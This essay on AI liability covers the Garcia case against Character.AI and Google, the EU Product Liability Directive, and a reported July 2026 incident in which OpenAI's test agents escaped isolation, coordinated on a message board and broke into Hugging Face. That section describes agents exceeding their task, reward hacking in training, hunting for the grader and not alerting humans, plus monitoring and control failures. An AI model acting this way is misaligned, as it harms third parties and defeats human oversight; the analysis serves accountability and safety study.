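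Conway allowed all four to proceed. The only claim she rejected outright was that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia.

Under strict liability, a claim for defective design can succeed without proof of carelessness. But strict liability applies only to products, and American courts generally do not count ideas or words as products. Conway therefore separated the app from what the Characters said in it. Garcia could sue over the missing age check, which was a design choice, but not over the ideas in a conversation. A Florida court had made a similar distinction in a case against the taxi company Lyft, whose app had allegedly distracted a driver.

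Design and statements are harder to separate in a chatbot, because its design determines what it says. When a Character says that it is a real person, that is both a design feature and a statement. Conway counted human mannerisms as design. The companies also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim. Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

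Garcia also claimed negligence. In Florida, a company owes a duty of care if its conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others and it can control that risk. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that a company has to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it comes about. A developer therefore cannot avoid liability merely because nobody could have predicted a particular sentence from its model.

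A failure-to-warn claim fails if the claimant already knew of the danger or would not have read the warning. The defendants argued that Garcia should have alleged a habit of reading warnings, but Conway knew of no such requirement. This type of claim is suited to cases against the company that deals with the user. A supplier further up the chain may have no way to reach users, so it would have to warn the application builder instead.

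### Why the maker of a general-purpose part usually escapes

A company that makes sound electric motors is not normally liable when a customer puts one in a badly designed saw, because the customer chose the design. If the company were liable, it would have to inspect every product that contained its motors. The same reasoning would usually protect the developer of a general-purpose model that works as documented.

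The protection ends if the part is itself defective or if its maker substantially participates in building it into the product. Ordinary cooperation does not count as substantial participation. Conway cited a case in which a company had designed car seats together with the car maker Saturn. That court found no substantial participation, because most parts have to fit the product they go into.

Garcia's claim would also have failed if she had alleged only that Character.AI used technology similar to what Google had made public, because a company does not supply a part just because somebody else copies its ideas. But she alleged that Google had contributed its own intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without Google's processors. The District Court found this enough to let the claim proceed. Google replied that it "did not create, design, or manage"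 the app or any part of it, according to The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025).

The allegation about processors seems the weaker of the two. Nearly every AI company rents computing power, and a host that only provides servers has little influence on how a chatbot talks to children. A trial would have had to distinguish Google's role as a host from its alleged role as the source of the model.

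A supplier is liable for aiding another's wrong only if it actually knew of the wrong; it is not enough that it should have known. It must also have helped substantially, and routine services do not count. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter and other platforms had aided terrorists who used them, because the terrorists had used the same services as everybody else. Conway found Google's services different because they were available only to sophisticated customers and, on Garcia's account, tailored to Character Technologies. She also accepted that Google's internal research on LaMDA could support an inference that Google knew the app was defective.

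Both rules could discourage useful safety work. A developer that studies its model's dangers creates evidence of what it knew, which adds to the incentive Narayanan and Kapoor described to avoid looking for them. A developer that helps a builder adapt the model risks being held liable for participating too much, so it is safer from lawsuits if it sends only a password and a manual. Negligence law limits the first problem because it can hold a company liable for dangers it ought to have known about, and the car-seat case limits the second.

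Courts may also find other grounds for holding a supplier liable. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a California court allowed a claim that a company that sells software for screening job applicants had acted as the employer's agent. Under that theory, liability depends more on the supplier's part in the employer's decision than on whether its software is a product.

### The settlement and the bankruptcy

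A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its two founders and Google (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The companies also agreed to settle with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and the filings did not disclose the terms, according to the Associated Press (2026). The judge dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or ask to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

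No court therefore decided whether Google had supplied any part of the app, whether the app was defective or whether it had caused Setzer's death. No court finally decided whether the chatbot's output was speech, and Conway had not settled whether her court had jurisdiction over the two founders. Her ruling only allowed Garcia to try to prove that Google was liable as a component maker, and other courts do not have to follow it. In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, one of Garcia's lawyers called it historic that Google could be liable on that basis.

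Some cases do reach a verdict, such as the one a Los Angeles judge upheld against Meta and Google for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Google also faces a product liability claim over its chatbot Gemini on school laptops (Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*). That case may reveal little about the liability of component makers, because Gemini is Google's own product.

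Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the Character.AI team said it hoped to sell the company and would otherwise close the platform. A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) listed "potential litigation related liabilities" among the reasons the company could not continue in its present form. Anyone with a new claim against the company may recover little, so it matters greatly whether they can also sue a solvent supplier. The bankruptcy also gives lawyers a reason to pursue the richest supplier, even if another could have prevented the harm more easily.

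### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union has answered some of these questions in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985 and, like them, does not require proof of carelessness. It covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* moved this date one day earlier by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". The 1985 rules still cover older products. Each member state has to write the new rules into its own law.

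Software counts as a product under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). According to its preamble, this applies whether customers install the software or reach it over the internet. Companies can no longer avoid the rules by calling an app a service. But information is still not a product, so European courts may have to draw a line much like Conway's.

A component can be intangible, so the term should cover an AI model inside another company's product. If the product's manufacturer agreed to include a defective component, an injured person can claim from that manufacturer, the component's maker or both. The injured person does not have to show that the component's maker participated in the design. But the component must itself be defective, and its maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the product's design or the manufacturer's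 instructions. The result for a sound general-purpose part is close to the one in Florida.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects, and the original developer is not.

The Directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if the company refuses, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The claimant can establish this difficulty without explaining how the AI works. The company can rebut each presumption.

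### Who would pay for the omitted allergy

Suppose the builder first sells the doctors' notes software in spring 2027, and the developer's stricter update follows that June. The injured patient would have a good claim against the builder. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect in foreseeable use, and it is foreseeable that a hurried doctor will rely on a summary. A notice saying "Always check the full notes" would not protect the builder, because under the preamble to the European Union's directive, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

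The patient's complaint is that the software dropped part of the file. This concerns how the software works, although the builder might argue that a summary is information. Under the Directive, a manufacturer cannot avoid liability on the ground that the defect appeared only after the sale if the cause was a software update within its control. That includes another company's updates that the manufacturer has authorised or consented to. The builder probably consented by building its product on a model that the developer could update. It could still escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but a test on one long file would have revealed it.

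The developer would probably not be liable. The builder set the 150-word limit, and it is hard to call the developer's model defective for following it more exactly. The patient could reply that the product had worked until the developer changed the model without notice. That is a good reason to require notice by law or contract, but a weak argument that the model was defective.

The hospital is not a manufacturer unless it puts its own name on the software. It might still be liable under national law for negligence in shortening the appointments. The builder could not reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the hospital or the doctor, so the doctor would not become a liability sink in the patient's claim. A court could reduce the award if the patient had carelessly contributed to the injury, for example by denying the allergy when asked.

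The patient would still have to show that the omission led to the prescription, using the original file, the summary the doctor saw, and evidence that the doctor would otherwise have chosen a different drug. The hospital has the file, and the builder might have to disclose the rest from its logs. If the builder kept no copy of the summary, the patient could ask the court to accept that a defect was likely instead of requiring proof of one.

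### Contracts that move the cost

Companies can agree among themselves who ultimately pays, but under the Directive no contract can reduce what an injured person may claim. Suppose the June update had instead made the model misread a standard abbreviation for penicillin, causing an injury that cost the patient €100,000. The model would then probably be defective, and the patient could claim the full sum from either the developer or the builder.

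If the builder had promised in its contract to cover the developer's liability, the developer could pay the patient and recover €100,000 from the builder. If the builder was bankrupt, the developer would bear the loss. The patient would receive €100,000 in both cases, provided one of the two could pay.

Such a contract can still affect safety. A developer that expects the builder to reimburse it has less reason to test medical abbreviations, although only the developer can correct the model. A better contract would make each company pay for the faults it can prevent. The Directive deliberately allows one exception, in which a small software company can get its customer to waive any right to recover money from it for a defective component. The customer then bears the cost, which is meant to help small companies innovate.

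Contracts have more effect on losses that the Directive does not cover, such as purely financial losses, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan's terms leave the client to bear losses from an AI agent, and notes that the Directive does not cover lost money. An applicant rejected by biased software would also have to rely on another law.

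The EU had considered a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talked to Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were divided over whether to revive such rules.

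### How well liability assigns safety

Liability has the advantage that it can apply to a company even when no regulation assigns that company a task. The claim against Google in Garcia did not need a statute that named Google as a model developer or set a computing threshold. Similarly, if the notes software is only an administrative aid, the EU AI Act does not require anyone to test whether it omits allergies. But the builder may still have to compensate a patient injured by an omission, which gives the builder a reason to run the test anyway.

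The incentive is weaker than the size of the harm would suggest, because many victims never recover anything. Suppose a separate allergy field would cost the builder €50,000 and prevent two injuries of €100,000 each. It is clearly worth adding. But if only one victim in five obtains compensation, the builder expects to pay

0.2 × 2 × €100,000 = €40,000,

so it saves €10,000 by leaving the field out, unless it also fears losing customers. One in five could be optimistic for this hazard, since a patient may blame the doctor and never learn that a summary existed. Under the European Union's rules, a claim must begin within three years of when the patient knew, or should have known, of the injury, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation usually ends ten years after the product went on sale.

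When the parties to a liability case settle in private, other companies also learn little about which design choices a court would have found dangerous. A settlement can still be the right choice for a family, because it spares them a trial and may pay them sooner. Blycha and colleagues complain that answers about legal responsibility for AI agents arrive "slowly, retrospectively", if at all. Garcia's case ended almost two years after her son's death without any finding of fact. A public investigation like the NTSB's in Tempe could have established what happened even if the family had settled.

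The Directive also does little about harm before a product is on sale. If an experimental agent damages a stranger's computers during a test, its developer may escape liability under the Directive by proving that it had not placed the agent on the market or put it into service. Other laws have to cover such cases, as in California's suit against OpenAI.

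## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking anyone without authorisation. The evidence supports both a model-centred explanation, because training had rewarded the agents for cheating, and a systemic one, because OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs since May and let the tests continue.

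### The test and the attack

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can use a particular flaw to break into a piece of software. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it switched off the filters that normally block such work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can already use.

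| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet, and around then an OpenAI team noticed messages and forbidden internet use |
| 27 June | An alert led OpenAI's on-call staff to ExploitGym, but they advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken over the internal service that carried their messages, and rebuilt it |
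| 7 July | OpenAI restarted its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which shut them out on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing whose agents were behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |

Between 8 and 13 July, the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others agreed on ways to veto risky steps. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the rest.

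On the morning of 11 July, an agent found a way to read private files on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds more abandoned other projects to join in. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They copied four private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the models and data the company offers to the public.

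Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven of the attack's main coordinators. METR could not establish why. OpenAI did not learn of the attack for another week.

METR looked for the agents' motives in their written reasoning, the text a model produces before it acts. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. But they had read the ExploitGym research paper and inferred that an automated scorer would check their actions and reject an answer obtained by cheating. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked.

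OpenAI (2026) first attributed the attack to a search for the answers themselves. METR used AI tools to classify 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The tools classified about 60 as mainly seeking the scorer and about 30 as mainly seeking answers or other agents' work, but METR did not have time to check these classifications closely. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

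### What training had rewarded

The agents' mistake about the scorer does not explain why they were willing to attack another company. Their reasoning often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One agent acknowledged this, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access, although it had probably joined the attack.

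Such restraint was rare. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found no agent that tried to alert a human and only three to six that considered it.

OpenAI traces much of this behaviour to training, in which a model attempts many tasks and a scoring program reinforces whatever succeeds. One task was to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and earned a reward. Another task was to give a social media post a particular time stamp, although the site had no function for this. The agent took control of the computer to change the time, and again earned a reward.

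OpenAI had also trained the research model to persist at long tasks and work with other agents, two abilities that make a model more useful. When the company later reviewed one of the training runs behind this model, it found that agents probed their surroundings more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

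OpenAI could have seen these trends before July, because it found them in records it already had. Designing a test to reveal the behaviour would have been harder. In OpenAI's own trials, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task from this group was therefore about

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

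times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. A short test with solvable tasks could easily have found nothing wrong. A long test of a single agent might have missed the problem too, since Vaid's experiments showed how much more often agents cheat after seeing a teammate do it.

The model-centred approach would have required OpenAI to check what its training was rewarding and to intervene when cheating became more common. OpenAI would also have had to test groups of agents on impossible tasks, using imitation targets instead of real companies. It now promises to set thresholds for intervening in training and to run alignment tests on models it uses only internally. But outsiders have not checked its explanation of how the behaviour arose. METR's remit excluded that question, and OpenAI removed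 some details of the research model's training from METR's report.

### Who could have stopped the test

The same model would have been much less dangerous in a different test. After the incident, OpenAI gave models ExploitGym tasks with the standing instructions and software it uses for customers. In these preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that a second model, which it offers customers for reviewing risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the runs it checked.

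OpenAI had a good reason to switch off its cyber filters, which would have blocked the test. That reason applies much less to the instructions and the reviewing model. An agent can show how well it attacks its assigned target while another model stops it from attacking anything else.

Even a hundredfold reduction in the share of agents that attack outside systems may not be enough when a company runs so many agents. Suppose better instructions reduce that share from one in 20 to one in 2,000. A test with 20,000 agents would still include about ten attackers, and if they could post to a shared board, the others could learn from them, so the rest of the test's design matters too.

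| Task | Who had it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the test | Outside researchers wrote the tasks; OpenAI chose how many agents to run and for how long | By the researchers' own estimate, 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks had no solution, which they had not intended |
| Granting access | OpenAI | Agents that were supposed to work alone shared an internal service |
| Watching | OpenAI | It monitored agents' reasoning mainly when its staff used them for coding, and much less in research tests |
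| Stopping the test | OpenAI | On-call staff let it run on 27 June, and the company approved a restart on 7 July |

On-call staff had traced the 27 June alert to agents using the internal service as a message board. But when the service failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incidents did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. The company repaired the flaws it had found, as it might after an ordinary break-in, and restarted the tests without changing the agents' behaviour. The agents reached the internet again within about a day.

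The systemic approach would have required a rule that a test stops when an agent gets out, and stays stopped until somebody can explain why. A safety case for the test would have had to specify who could make that decision. OpenAI's plan to "clarify decision rights" for such incidents suggests this had been unclear. Under its new procedure, staff who receive a serious alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

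The agents also needed a way to report what they saw. In a few transcripts, METR found that the agent considered reporting the breach but saw no way to do so. A reporting channel would be easy to add, although most agents never considered using one.

On this evidence, pausing the test on 27 June was the simplest way to prevent the break-in, and it required no advance in training. But a company cannot rely on isolation indefinitely, because these agents kept finding previously unknown flaws. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model regained control of the rebuilt service using material that earlier agents had left there. If OpenAI kept rewarding cheating in training, its security staff would have to find every new flaw before the agents did.

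### Who had to warn the victims

Hugging Face detected the attack through its own AI-based monitoring, without OpenAI's help. Its staff then had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried leading commercial models, but the safeguards blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands. The models lacked the information to distinguish a defender from an attacker, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted. The company instead used an open-weight model on its own computers. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders greater access. This solves the problem for Hugging Face, but future victims outside the programme would still face it.

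Hugging Face could not tell which model was behind the attack. It suspected either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, so the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

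On 26 May, OpenAI's agents used other people's login credentials to create content on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no connection between this and the July attack. But if it had investigated at the time, it might have been able to warn Hugging Face earlier, giving it more than six weeks to prepare for agents of this kind.

The Australian government waited far longer for a warning, learning only in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". The small effects do not excuse the delay, because the government could not judge them for itself until September.

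The right remedy depends on when OpenAI found out about the breach. If it knew in June, the remedy is a duty to tell the government promptly. If it found out only later, it first needed to monitor what its agents were doing on other people's systems. A reporting deadline that runs from when a company discovers an incident could reward the company for not looking for incidents.

Even if the alert of 27 June had counted as a critical safety incident under California's SB 53, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it, until 12 July, and by then the agents were already inside Hugging Face. The report would have gone to the state, not to the company under attack. A duty to warn a likely victim needs a shorter deadline and has to apply before the developer is certain of the cause.

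### One company in most of the roles

In the penicillin case, different organisations held the facts that together revealed the hazard. Here, OpenAI trained the models, set up the test, ran the servers, and deployed and monitored the agents. A law that divided duties between developer and deployer would have given both sets to OpenAI. A hospital can complain about faulty software or refuse to use it, but OpenAI's test had no separate customer who could do the same.

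OpenAI also controlled most of the evidence afterwards. It let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days. They had unusually broad access, including to more than a thousand transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The agreed questions did not cover how well its safeguards and response had worked. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

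The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it made errors and tended to accept the perspective of the agents it reviewed. METR could not rule out that it had also been deceptive. OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts support the broad outline, so it is still credible, but the counts of motives are much less certain.

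According to The Decoder, METR wants wider investigations in which independent researchers examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. The NTSB did not need Uber's permission to investigate the company's safety culture in the Tempe case, but METR could investigate OpenAI only on terms the company accepted. METR acknowledged that its wish not to discourage future invitations had influenced some decisions about the report.

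Outside scrutiny matters because a company's own account can leave out a lot. OpenAI's first statement described a "highly isolated" test environment and did not mention the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, which the company disclosed later in its technical report. OpenAI may not have understood the importance of the alerts in July, but readers of the first statement could not have known that the company had missed earlier chances to stop the agents.

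If the roles were separated, the people who can stop a test would not answer to the team that wants its results. An outside body would also need the right to see the alerts and logs. OpenAI's plan partly separates the roles by bringing security and safety staff into decisions about serious alerts. A committee of its foundation's board oversees the company's safety practices, but the plan gives nobody outside OpenAI the power to stop a test. Outside monitors would see trade secrets, and their false alarms would delay research. Those drawbacks are easier to justify for a test that runs tens of thousands of agents without the usual safeguards than for routine work.

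### California's suit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", as *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) quotes it. The allegation implies that OpenAI has a duty to take care during development, whether or not it ever sells the model.

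That timing matters because OpenAI ran the research model only internally and never released it, so a duty that began at release would not have covered it. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which announces a demand by 15 states for transparency and accountability, wrongly describes the company as having "released" an experimental model.

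Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that California calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers the public, and alleges that the company's safety promises were deceptive. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

The complaint covers more than the Hugging Face break-in. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegations that OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. The other incidents could matter to the nuisance claim, because a break-in at one company does not by itself show a danger to the public.

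OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated constructively with the attorney general's office. METR's report gives the first point some support, since it mentions improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. But a tendency common to all leading models does not explain why OpenAI let the test continue after 27 June.

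The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, quotes the state's claim that it was "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare and unexpected combination of events. Nuisance and deception are different claims from negligence, but it is still sensible to judge OpenAI's conduct by the negligence test that Blycha and colleagues describe, which is whether a company could foresee the kind of harm. By the end of June, OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission and take part in coordinated activity that an alert had flagged as suspicious. They had reason to expect an intrusion somewhere, even if they could not have known the target would be Hugging Face.

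The suit is at an early stage, and no court has tested these allegations. Much of the public evidence about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI's own report, so the case could make other companies more reluctant to publish such details. The bar on using NTSB reports in civil claims partly avoids this problem after transport accidents. With a similar rule and compulsory investigations for AI incidents, companies would have to cooperate but would have less reason to fear the findings.
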